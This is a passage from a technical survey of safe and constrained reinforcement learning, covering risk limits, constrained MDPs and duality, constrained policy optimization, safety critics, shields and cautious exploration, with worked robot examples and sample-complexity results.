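A limit on every run implies the other three. A CVaR limit implies the limits on the average and on the probability of violation. For example, if more than a tenth of runs have a cost above 10, the worst tenth must also average above 10. Neither of these two limits implies the other. Even together, they don't imply the CVaR limit, since the third robot meets both but far exceeds it.

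When costs can't be negative, a strict enough limit on the average cost also limits the probability of a violation. If C averages 1, it can reach 10 on at most a tenth of runs. If a run costs 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of an error.

The strictest kind of limit often can't be met, because no policy can rule out falls if every available action carries some chance of one. García and Fernández object that constrained methods don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. This is true of limits on averages, which allow a disaster on any particular run, but not of a limit on every run. They also describe a limit on recoverability, which requires a minimum probability that the agent can return to where it started. This limit suits machines such as helicopters, which can't recover by themselves after a crash.

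For most limits on individual runs, the agent must track its costs as they build up. A robot allowed ten scrapes per trip should drive differently after nine scrapes than after none. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) therefore adds the cost so far to the state and penalizes the reward when the agent breaks the limit. The same method handles limits on expected cost, probability of violation and CVaR.

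In 2022, Sootla and colleagues made the penalty for breaking the limit infinite, to satisfy the limit on every run. But under this penalty, a policy that fails once in a million runs scores no better than one that always fails. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove bounds on the reward lost during learning and the total violation.

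### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the theory concerns limits on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus one or more costs with a limit on each. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the task is to find the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

subject to

Jᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗcᵢ,ₜ] ≤ dᵢ for every i,

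where cᵢ,ₜ is the i-th cost at step t and dᵢ is its limit. With finitely many states and actions and known probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy exactly.

Rewards and costs share a discount rate here, so under mild conditions some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimal policy of this kind may not exist when the agent discounts its rewards but not its risk. But a designer who wants to limit the actual probability of a crash has to leave the risk undiscounted.

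For the three routes, suppose the limit on the chance of a fall is 2 percent. The best policy chooses at random between Short and Middle. If it takes Short on a fraction x of trips, its fall rate is 0.05x + 0.01(1 − x), which reaches 0.02 at x = 0.25. The expected return is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 8.315, or about 8.49. A designer who doesn't want the route chosen at random would have to use Middle, with an expected return of 8.315.

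### Zero duality gap

The previous section described how to replace a limit with a weight that rises and falls with the measured cost. To see how much the best possible weight can achieve, write a policy's score as

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where C(π) is now the policy's expected cost. At any λ of zero or more, a policy within the limit scores at least its own return. The highest score over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible, and the duality gap is whatever difference remains between the lowest bound and the best return.

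With the 2 percent limit, the scores are:

- Short: 9 − 0.03λ
- Middle: 8.315 + 0.01λ
- Long: 4 + 0.02λ

As λ varies, the largest of the three values reaches its minimum of about 8.49 at λ ≈ 17.1, where Short and Middle tie. The best mixture's return equals this minimum, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that there is generally no duality gap if all rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with a margin. This isn't obvious, because the problem is nonconvex in the policy and such problems often have a gap.

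The proof replaces each policy with its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Returns and costs are linear in these shares, and any mixture of two policies' shares is itself the occupation measure of some policy. So if one policy is best at a limit of 1 percent and another at 5 percent, other policies achieve every mixture of their returns and risks. A graph of the best return against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. A standard theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

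The same graph shows why no weight would select Middle if it were worth only 4.8, as in the earlier example. A mixture of Short and Long with Middle's fall rate of 1 percent would return 5, so Middle would lie below the line between them. If the agent had to stick to one route, the gap would be 1.2, because the lowest bound is 6 and the best return is 4.8. The zero gap therefore depends on letting the agent choose between routes at random.

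It also depends on the agent being able to represent the policies it needs. Paternain and colleagues show that a neural network loses little if it can approximate any policy closely enough. If its action probabilities differ from the policy's by at most e in total in each state, its occupation measure differs by at most e/(1 − γ) in total. That bound can still be large. At γ = 0.99, an e of 0.01 allows a difference of 1, and the largest possible difference is 2.

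The theorem also assumes a single environment with fixed probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability may lie anywhere within a range and the agent must plan for the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

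### Why the best weight does not give a safe policy

Even with a zero gap, an agent trained at the best weight may break the limit. At λ ≈ 17.1, an agent that always takes Short has the highest score, yet it falls on 5 percent of its trips. Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods that adjust the weight converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. But the same four researchers later showed, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy.

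In one example, an agent monitors two regions from a base. It can go from the base to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

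If weights replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed amount for each step in a region, which can differ between the two regions. If both amounts are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one amount is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

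Such ties are probably common. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained problem often requires some randomness. At the best weight, both kinds of policy tie for the highest score.

One remedy is to average over policies. As the weight moves up and down during training, the policies it produces can meet the limit on average even if none of them meets it alone. The designer can save these policies and use each as often as it appeared in training. In the three-route example, this means taking Short on one trip in four. Neural networks usually have to be stored separately, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour.

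Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the weight part of the state. During training, the agent learns how to act at many weights. After training, it keeps updating the weights according to how well it has met its requirements. In the monitoring example, a region's weight measures how far the agent has fallen behind on its visits there. When that weight exceeds both 1 and the other region's weight, the agent goes to the region and stays until it has caught up.

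They prove that the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1. Its average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the weights and B is the largest difference between one step's reward and its required average. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, and that the estimates of each policy's performance between updates are unbiased.

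Learning the responses in advance also avoids a delay. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent on the monitoring problem in the usual way, one weight passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the agent didn't relearn its policy and switch until about 390,000. In a larger test, an agent using their method had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But a guarantee about long-run averages is more useful for a fleet that makes thousands of trips than for a single robot that can't recover from a fall.

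### Keeping each policy update within the limit

With an adjustable weight, the policies the agent uses along the way can break the limit freely. Achiam and colleagues designed an algorithm, constrained policy optimization, that tries to keep every policy within it. The algorithm needs a cost signal but no model of the environment. It can start from a policy that breaks the limit, in which case step 4 below may be needed to bring the cost down. Each update has four steps:

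1. Run the current policy to estimate its return, its cost and how both would change with the policy.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current one and have a predicted cost within the limit.
3. If the data show that this step would break the limit after all, take a smaller one.
4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the return and lower the cost as fast as possible.

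The algorithm relies on predictions because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, data from the current policy alone are not enough to calculate a new policy's true return or cost. The predictions are accurate only for small changes. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2h) × γm/(1 − γ)²

Here h is the largest average difference the update allows between the old and new policies, measured by KL divergence. The number m is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose all later ones.

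This bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400m. If the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the episode, the expected cost cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless m is below about 0.0007. The bound also applies to the exact update, which requires too much computation for a large neural network, so the working algorithm approximates that update.

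In experiments, the algorithm did far better than the bound guarantees. Simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The algorithm kept their costs close to the limit in every task, while agents with an adjustable weight often overshot or undershot it. With an adjustable weight, for example, a four-legged robot exceeded its limit when it learned to run, because its costs rose faster than the weight did. With a fixed weight of 1, the same robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding to the agent's cost a learned estimate of its chance of soon entering an unsafe state. This removed most of the remaining violations.

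*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits each policy update into two steps. The agent first changes its policy to earn more reward, then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the constraint. This keeps each update solvable, and the method matched or outperformed earlier ones.

### Checking actions with a learned safety critic

A designer can also restrict individual actions. A safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure, much like Geibel and Wysotzki's risk table. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained to overestimate this probability. The training rule raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous.

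Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws again. After 100 draws without success, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

(1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − failure rate in the last round of training).

With γ = 0.99, a permitted failure rate of 3 percent and a recent failure rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate were 5 percent, the threshold would be negative. No action could meet it, since a probability can't be below zero, so at every step the agent would take the least risky of the actions it had drawn until its failure rate came down.

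The method needs no model, only a signal when a failure occurs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update, with high probability, the chance of failure is at most

permitted rate + sampling error + √(2h) × γm/(1 − γ)² − overestimate/(1 − γ)

The third term also loosens the bound for constrained policy optimization. The critic's pessimism helps offset this term, but with the same γ and h as before, the average overestimate would have to be 14 times m to cancel it. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred even when the permitted rate was zero, because the critic is inaccurate until the agent has learned what is dangerous.

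### Correcting an action or handing over control

When actions are continuous, as with steering, a small correction may be enough. Suppose a robot is 0.8 metres from the middle of a path whose edge is 1 metre from the middle, and the agent's steering command would move it another 0.3 metres outwards. The smallest correction that keeps the robot on the path reduces this to 0.2 metres. With several controls, the smallest correction gives the permitted combination closest to the agent's command. The Lagrange multiplier in this optimisation problem measures how strongly the limit restricts the agent's choice.

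*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) adds a safety layer of this kind between the agent and its environment. In recordings of a simulated spaceship flying through a corridor, the layer intervened less and less often as the agent learned to avoid the walls. The layer relies on predictions of what each action will do, so errors in those predictions weaken the protection.

A safety check that covers only the next step can also detect danger too late. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, but a check that covers the next tenth of a second detects an edge only once the robot is within 0.2 metres of it. The check therefore has to establish whether the robot could still stop safely after the next step.

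Some safety filters enforce a safety limit by accepting an action only if a backup policy could recover from it, and otherwise handing control to the backup. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies filters that must keep the probability of wrongly accepting an action below a set level while refusing as few safe actions as possible. These filters receive only a learned summary of what the robot observes. If a recoverable situation and an unrecoverable one have the same summary, the filter can't distinguish them and may have to refuse the action in both.

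*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tests many random control sequences at each step. The filter is meant to override the agent only when a random sequence is unlikely to be safe. If 5 percent of sequences were safe, for example, 100 independent samples would all be unsafe only 0.6 percent of the time. Testing many sequences reduces needless interventions, but the filter needs a way to predict where each one would lead.

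### Shields computed from a model

A shield uses a model to plan for dangers that are many steps away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer states the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds". The designer also supplies a simplified model of everything the environment might do, but doesn't need to know the probabilities or rewards.

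An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of those states.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. The inflow valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The model omits how much energy the heater uses at each water level, which the agent learns by trial and error while the shield keeps the tank within its limits.

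A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe action the agent has picked. With replacement, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the safety requirement in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because every action it blocks could lead to a violation in some such environment.

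Because this guarantee covers every run, a shield can be very restrictive. Of the three routes, it would allow only Long, since Short and Middle can both end in a fall.

### Shields that allow some risk

A shield needs probabilities to enforce a limit such as 2 percent. One common design blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee any overall limit, because the risks the shield allows add up. If a robot passes ten ledges and the shield allows a 1 percent risk at each, the robot can fall on 9.6 percent of its trips.

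Heck and colleagues also prove that any shield that always enforces a probability limit must interfere with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In either corridor it can drive on safely or take an action that is certain to cause a crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50 percent. A policy that crashes only in the left corridor meets the limit, as does one that crashes only in the right. A shield that leaves both policies alone must permit the crash in each corridor, so it also permits a policy that crashes every time. The shield's decision in one corridor can't depend on what the robot would have done in the other.

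Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their pessimistic shield calculates the risk as if the agent behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more actions than an ordinary shield. Their optimistic shield calculates the risk as if the agent behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weaker.

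A better compromise is to commit to one set of acceptable policies, such as those that crash only in the left corridor, and make that set as large as the limit allows. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from records of what agents have done. The shields are safe at every stage and become more permissive over time, but they can require many records.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent decide in advance how to distribute its permitted risk across future states. They add to the state a risk budget, the highest permitted probability of reaching an unsafe state from then on. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, can't exceed the current budget, and no state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.

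In the corridor example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, and the shield would then permit a crash only in the left. For a more practical case, suppose a robot with a budget of 2 percent is equally likely to reach the three routes or a harmless route worth 9. The harmless route needs no budget, which leaves 4 percent for when the robot reaches the three routes. It can then take Short 75 percent of the time and Middle otherwise, which raises its average return from 8.49 to 8.83.

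They prove that every policy based on the current state and budget keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the limit, both during and after training. The best such policy also comes close to the best possible return within the limit. The designer must know the probabilities that affect safety, but the agent can learn the rewards with any standard algorithm.

The estimate of each state's lowest achievable risk must not be too low. If ordinary dynamic programming starts with a risk of zero for every safe state and works upwards, stopping it early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use versions that give an upper bound on the risk.

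Other researchers are trying to get similar protection without a complete model. *ProSh* (2025) also uses a risk budget, but its agent learns the lowest achievable risk from experience. The guarantee then depends on how accurate that estimate is, and the proofs mainly cover environments without randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends a shield that checks only one or a few steps ahead with a learned estimate of the chance that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without reducing task performance.

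*ActSafe* (2024) learns a model of the environment as it explores. Its agent explores where the model's predictions are most uncertain, but uses only policies that look safe under pessimistic assumptions. If the environment's dynamics satisfy a smoothness condition, the method guarantees safe exploration and finds a nearly optimal policy within a finite number of episodes. The designer has to assume that the condition holds before the first episode, when there are no data to test it.

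## What caution during learning costs and protects

A shield protects an agent starting with its first step because the designer supplies a model of the danger. An agent that acts on a score such as Q − λ × risk usually has to learn the danger itself, and its risk estimate is not based on any data when training begins.

### A learned risk estimate comes late

Suppose the robot already knows the value of each of the three routes, but not how often it will fall. Its risk estimates start at zero, the step size is 0.1 and the safety weight λ is 100. If it knew the true risks, it would take Middle. With every estimate at zero, the risk term has no effect, so the robot takes Short until it falls, on average after 20 trips. The fall raises Short's estimated risk to 0.1 and lowers its score from 9 to −1, so the robot switches to another route.

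García and Fernández consider this the main drawback of methods like Law's and Gehring and Precup's, which guide exploration with a learned risk measure. They make the same criticism of worst-case and risk-sensitive updates.

García and Fernández (2012) support their objection with experiments in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested Geibel and Wysotzki's method on several simulated tasks, starting each agent from a copy of a safe policy. When the agent gave risk most of the weight, a simulated helicopter began to crash less often only after about 3,000 episodes, once the agent had learned the risk function. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, failures began to fall only after about 6,000 episodes. In a business simulation, where the error state was bankruptcy, the agent never went bankrupt often enough to learn the risk. García and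 Fernández had adapted the method to continuous actions themselves, so a better-tuned version might learn sooner.

Rare dangers take the longest to measure. To be 95 percent confident that Middle's fall rate is below 2 percent, the robot needs 149 trips in a row without a fall. Middle's true rate is 1 percent, so the robot has a 78 percent chance of falling at least once during those trips.

### Why prior knowledge is necessary

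No exploration rule can guarantee safety for an agent that starts with no knowledge. Suppose the agent faces two identical doors, one of which opens onto a drop. If a rule opens the left door first with probability p, the agent falls with probability p when the drop is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or higher. With ten such pairs in a row and every layout equally likely, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through on its first attempt.

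The agent could refuse to open any door. But then it never learns which doors are safe, and it still has to know that waiting is harmless. To do better, it needs information from somewhere other than its own accidents:

| Prior knowledge | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | The agent does not have to begin with random actions | The agent must depart from the policy to improve on it |
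| A model of the environment | The agent can predict a danger before meeting it | The model may leave a danger out |
| Smoothness | The agent can expect similar actions in similar states to have similar effects | A few centimetres can separate a path from a drop |
| Demonstrations | The agent can copy behaviour that avoids whole regions of danger | The agent may reach a state that the teacher never showed it |
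| Practice in simulation | The agent can crash without doing damage | The agent may exploit simplifications in the simulator |

A teacher can also give advice while the agent learns. García and Fernández point out that a human may step in on one occasion and stay silent on a very similar one. Many agents that ask for help judge danger only from their current state, so they may recognize it too late to react.

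### Exploring around a safe policy

PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), the method that García and Fernández proposed in 2012, combines a safe starting policy with an assumption of smoothness. The starting policy, called the baseline, can be a simple hand-written controller. It must be safe, but it can be far from the best. The agent learns in two stages:

1. It copies the baseline by storing pairs of states and actions. A state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. In a known state the agent repeats the stored action, and in an unknown state the baseline acts and the agent stores the new pair.
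2. It adds small random changes, with standard deviation σ, to the stored actions. The baseline still takes over in unknown states. The agent learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one did better than expected.

The method treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, which the agent can use before it has had any accidents. σ sets how far the agent strays from familiar behavior, and at σ = 0 it never tries anything new.

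In the first test, the agent had to park a car without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The baseline averaged a reward of 4.75 per trial. With σ = 0.09, PI-SRL averaged about 6.1 over 500 trials but had 78.8 collisions. With σ = 0.0009, it had no collisions but improved only slightly on the copied policy. Raising σ to 0.9 caused many more collisions and lowered the reward.

The helicopter results were better. The baseline's average reward was about −78,000 per episode. With σ = 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes and never crashed. Increasing σ tenfold improved the average to about −15,000 but led to a few crashes. The winner of a 2009 helicopter competition, a method that evolves neural networks from copies of safe policies, averaged about −14,300 but crashed considerably more often.

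These results depend on the quality of the baseline policy. When García and Fernández started the helicopter agent with a policy that crashed occasionally, it still learned to fly well but crashed more along the way. When they started it with a policy that crashed in nearly every episode, it improved somewhat and then got stuck.

A change in the environment can also remove the protection. García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the car's steering after the agent had copied the baseline. The car then collided repeatedly even at σ = 0, because the noise carried it into situations that the stored actions did not cover.

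The designer also has to find a suitable σ. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is high, so finding the limit on a real machine involves some damage to it.

### When caution prevents learning

The robot that fell on Short can also become too cautious. After its fall it switches to Middle, where it falls after about 100 trips. Its estimate of Middle's risk jumps to 0.1, ten times the true value, and Middle's score drops to −1.7. Long scores 4, so the robot takes Long from then on and never corrects its estimate of Middle, whose true score is 7.3.

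Agents that avoid whatever looks dangerous commonly have this bias. An agent that underestimates a risk eventually discovers its mistake because it keeps taking the action, but one that overestimates the risk stops collecting the data that would correct it.

Law's example of a cliff between an agent and its food is an extreme case. Suppose the only way past the cliff carries a 1 percent risk. An agent with a limit of 0.5 percent should never cross, and more data would not change that. An agent with a limit of 2 percent that believes the risk is 5 percent will not cross either and will look just as cautious to an observer, although a few attempts might correct its belief.

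Training on the worst outcomes can cause the same problem even when the agent collects its own data. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success". An agent that uses policy gradients to maximize CVaR learns only from its worst runs. Suppose 5 of its first 100 runs reach the goal and return 4, while the other 95 return −10. At the 10% level, the agent learns from ten runs that all returned −10. It ignores the five successes, so training doesn't reinforce the actions that led to them.

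Greenberg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this traps the agent in a poor policy. They propose learning from all the runs at first and gradually narrowing the focus to the worst ones. Gehring and Precup suggested the opposite schedule, which starts cautious and relaxes. A robot that must survive its training needs the most caution at the start, but that is also when caution most hinders an agent from discovering how to succeed. If the agent can practise in a simulator, it can follow Greenberg and colleagues' schedule there without endangering a real machine.

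### Beliefs about where actions lead

An agent can avoid some of these errors by tracking how uncertain its risk estimate is. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does this, called Risk-aware Cautious Reinforcement Learning. For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state. The designer chooses the starting counts, called the prior, and each observed move adds 1 to the matching count. The expected probability of a move is its count divided by the total for that state and action.

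Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. It checks which nearby states are unsafe. Mitta and colleagues assume that it can see this within a short distance.
2. For each action, it computes the expected risk, which is the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps if it then acts as safely as it can.
3. It adds a margin for its own uncertainty:

   upper risk = expected risk + √(V × C/(1 − C))

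Here V is the variance of its belief about the risk, and C is the confidence it requires.
4. It applies the Boltzmann formula to Q to choose among the actions whose upper risk is within the limit. If no action qualifies, it takes one with the lowest expected risk.

The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state, so the margin shrinks and the agent gradually tries more actions. The margin also depends on the starting counts. Suppose a move could end in any of five cells, one of them unsafe. If the starting counts are 12 for the intended cell and 1 for each of the others, the expected risk is 1/16, or 6.25 percent, and the upper risk at C = 0.9 is about 24 percent. If the intended cell starts with 96 instead, the expected risk is 1 percent and the upper risk is about 4 percent.

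Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid in which the agent had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe areas, much as in Law's example. Moves slipped 4 percent of the time, and the agent could see two steps ahead. The table gives averages over ten agents. An episode ran out of time if the agent neither crossed the bridge nor ended in an unsafe state.

| Starting counts (intended cell : each other cell) | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Ended in an unsafe state |
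|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 (11%) |
| 1 : 1 | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 (28%) |
| 12 : 1 | 33% | 500 | 424 | 32 (6%) |
| 12 : 1 | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 (0.1%) |
| 96 : 1 | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 (3%) |
| 96 : 1 | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 (0.2%) |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 415 | 991 (66%) |

For the agent with even counts, a stricter limit led to a higher share of accidents. Under the 1 percent limit, every action near the edge looked too dangerous, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent chose to stay in a cell near the edge and remained there until it slipped. With a looser limit, the agent could try other moves and learn which ones led away from danger.

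The 96 : 1 counts match the true probabilities, yet at a limit of 1 percent they led to more accidents than the 12 : 1 counts. The agent with accurate counts correctly estimated the risk in a cell next to the danger at about 1 percent per step, and sometimes went there. The agent with 12 : 1 counts overestimated the risk and stayed one cell further away. A pessimistic prior can therefore make up for a loose limit, although tightening the limit to 0.33 percent worked almost as well and led to more crossings.

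Pessimism was much less successful when Mitta and colleagues also allowed diagonal moves. With 12:1 counts and a 1 percent limit, the agent crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and still had 14.5 accidents. With a 33 percent limit, it crossed 444.7 times and had 38.9 accidents.

In a version of Pac-Man, the ghost caught the cautious agent in about 25 percent of episodes, whether the agent looked two or three steps ahead. Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Q-learning, because the cautious agent could see which nearby states were unsafe, while Q-learning had to enter them to find out.

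### Seeking uncertainty or avoiding it

Other researchers have the agent seek out what it doesn't know. O’Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, introduced K-learning, which replaces action values with "knowledge values" that are higher when the agent is more uncertain. If there is only one decision and the agent's belief about an action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the knowledge value is

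K = μ + σ²/(2τ)

where τ is the temperature. The agent then chooses actions with the Boltzmann formula, using K in place of Q. Suppose τ = 1 and the agent believes that one action is worth 9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 8.3, with a standard deviation of 2. Their knowledge values are about 9.1 and 10.3, so the agent prefers the second. If the designer reversed the sign of the uncertainty term, the scores would be about 8.9 and 6.3, and the agent would stay with the first.

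The formula comes from exponential utility with a preference for risk, but the risk here is the agent's own ignorance, which shrinks as the agent learns. In longer tasks, each action gets a bonus inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried it, and the bonus passes back to earlier actions.

O'Donoghue tested K-learning on a grid where the agent moves down one row at each step and must go right every time to find the only real reward. Each step right gives a small negative reward on average. Q-learning with ε-greedy action selection failed to solve grids with more than 6 rows within 100,000 episodes, and a version with Boltzmann action selection solved grids with up to 14 rows. K-learning solved grids with 50 rows, and in one run it consistently collected the reward by episode 1,000. A cautious agent would do badly here because going right is unfamiliar and usually lowers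 its reward.

Nothing in that grid can damage the agent. If one of the unvisited cells were an error state, K-learning would steer the agent toward it just as it does toward the reward.

Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how much damage an accident does and how many later trips can benefit. Suppose the chance of a fall on Short is either 0 or 10 percent, with equal probability, and each fall does an extra 100 in damage. Short is then worth either 10 or −2 per trip, an average of 4, while Middle is worth about 7.3. A robot making only one trip should take Middle. A fleet could instead use Short and switch to Middle after the first fall. Compared with always using Middle, the fleet loses about 9.3 per trip for up to ten trips on average if Short is dangerous, and gains about 2.7 on every trip if Short is safe. Exploring is therefore worthwhile if the fleet has at least 34 trips to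 make and can continue after a fall.

When a mistake would end learning, the agent can explore uncertain states only if it can get back from them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) takes this approach. As García and Fernández describe it, the agent gets a larger bonus for moves that would reveal more unknown states, but it chooses only among policies that preserve its ability to return. A rover using this rule would avoid a crater it probably couldn't climb out of, even if entering would do no damage and would reveal a lot of new ground. The agent needs a model, or at least beliefs about one, to judge whether it can return.

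### How much data a cautious policy needs

Theorists often measure the cost of learning by regret. After each episode, they take the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent used, and add up these differences. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, proved the first such bounds for exponential utility. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, one of their algorithms has a regret of at most about

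(exp(3|β|H²) − 1)/(|β|H²) × √(H⁴S²AK)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. The second factor also appears in a bound for ordinary learning, so the first is the price of sensitivity to risk. At |β| = 0.1 and H = 20, it is about 3 × 10⁵⁰, which makes the bound useless in practice.

Most of that came from the proof method. In 2021, Fei and colleagues reduced the first factor to (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), which is about 3.2 for the same numbers. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, explain that analysing the exponentials directly keeps the Bellman equation intact, while converting back to ordinary values at each step lets errors compound.

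The remaining exponential growth reflects the real difficulty of observing rare failures. Suppose β = −0.5 and a policy returns 20, except in one run in 22,000, when it fails and returns 0. Its expected return is still 19.999, but its value under exponential utility is only about 18.6. An agent that tries the policy 22,000 times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing a failure, and then it cannot distinguish this policy from one that always returns 20. The number 22,000 is approximately exp(0.5 × 20). In general, a failure that lowers the return by L affects the value noticeably once its probability is about exp(−|β|L), and an agent needs about exp(|β|L) runs to see a failure that rare.

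The returns of the three routes also span 20. The value of exp(|β| × 20) is 7.4 at β = −0.1, the setting that led the robot to take Middle, and 22,000 at β = −0.5. A designer who wants an agent to be very cautious about rare disasters therefore has to supply far more data.

Fei and colleagues gave a lower bound in 2020 to show that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, found errors in the proof and proved a corrected version only for risk-seeking agents.

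Essakine and Vernade also study cautious agents, but they count the episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy instead of measuring regret. They prove that this number must grow like exp(|β|G), where G is the largest return possible in one episode, and they give an algorithm that matches this apart from smaller factors. Earlier results implied an upper bound of exp(2|β|H). G can be much smaller than H. If an episode has H = 100 steps but the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, G is 1. At |β| = 0.1, exp(|β|G) is about 1.1, while exp(|β|H) is about 22,000.

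The exponential growth remains under discounting when the agent applies the entropic risk measure again at every step. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent with a simulator that it can query from any state. The number of samples it needs grows like exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), which matches the known lower bound and has half the exponent of the best earlier guarantee. At γ = 0.99 and |β| = 0.1, halving the exponent reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to 22,000. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves that the growth is also unavoidable in the worst case when the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data.

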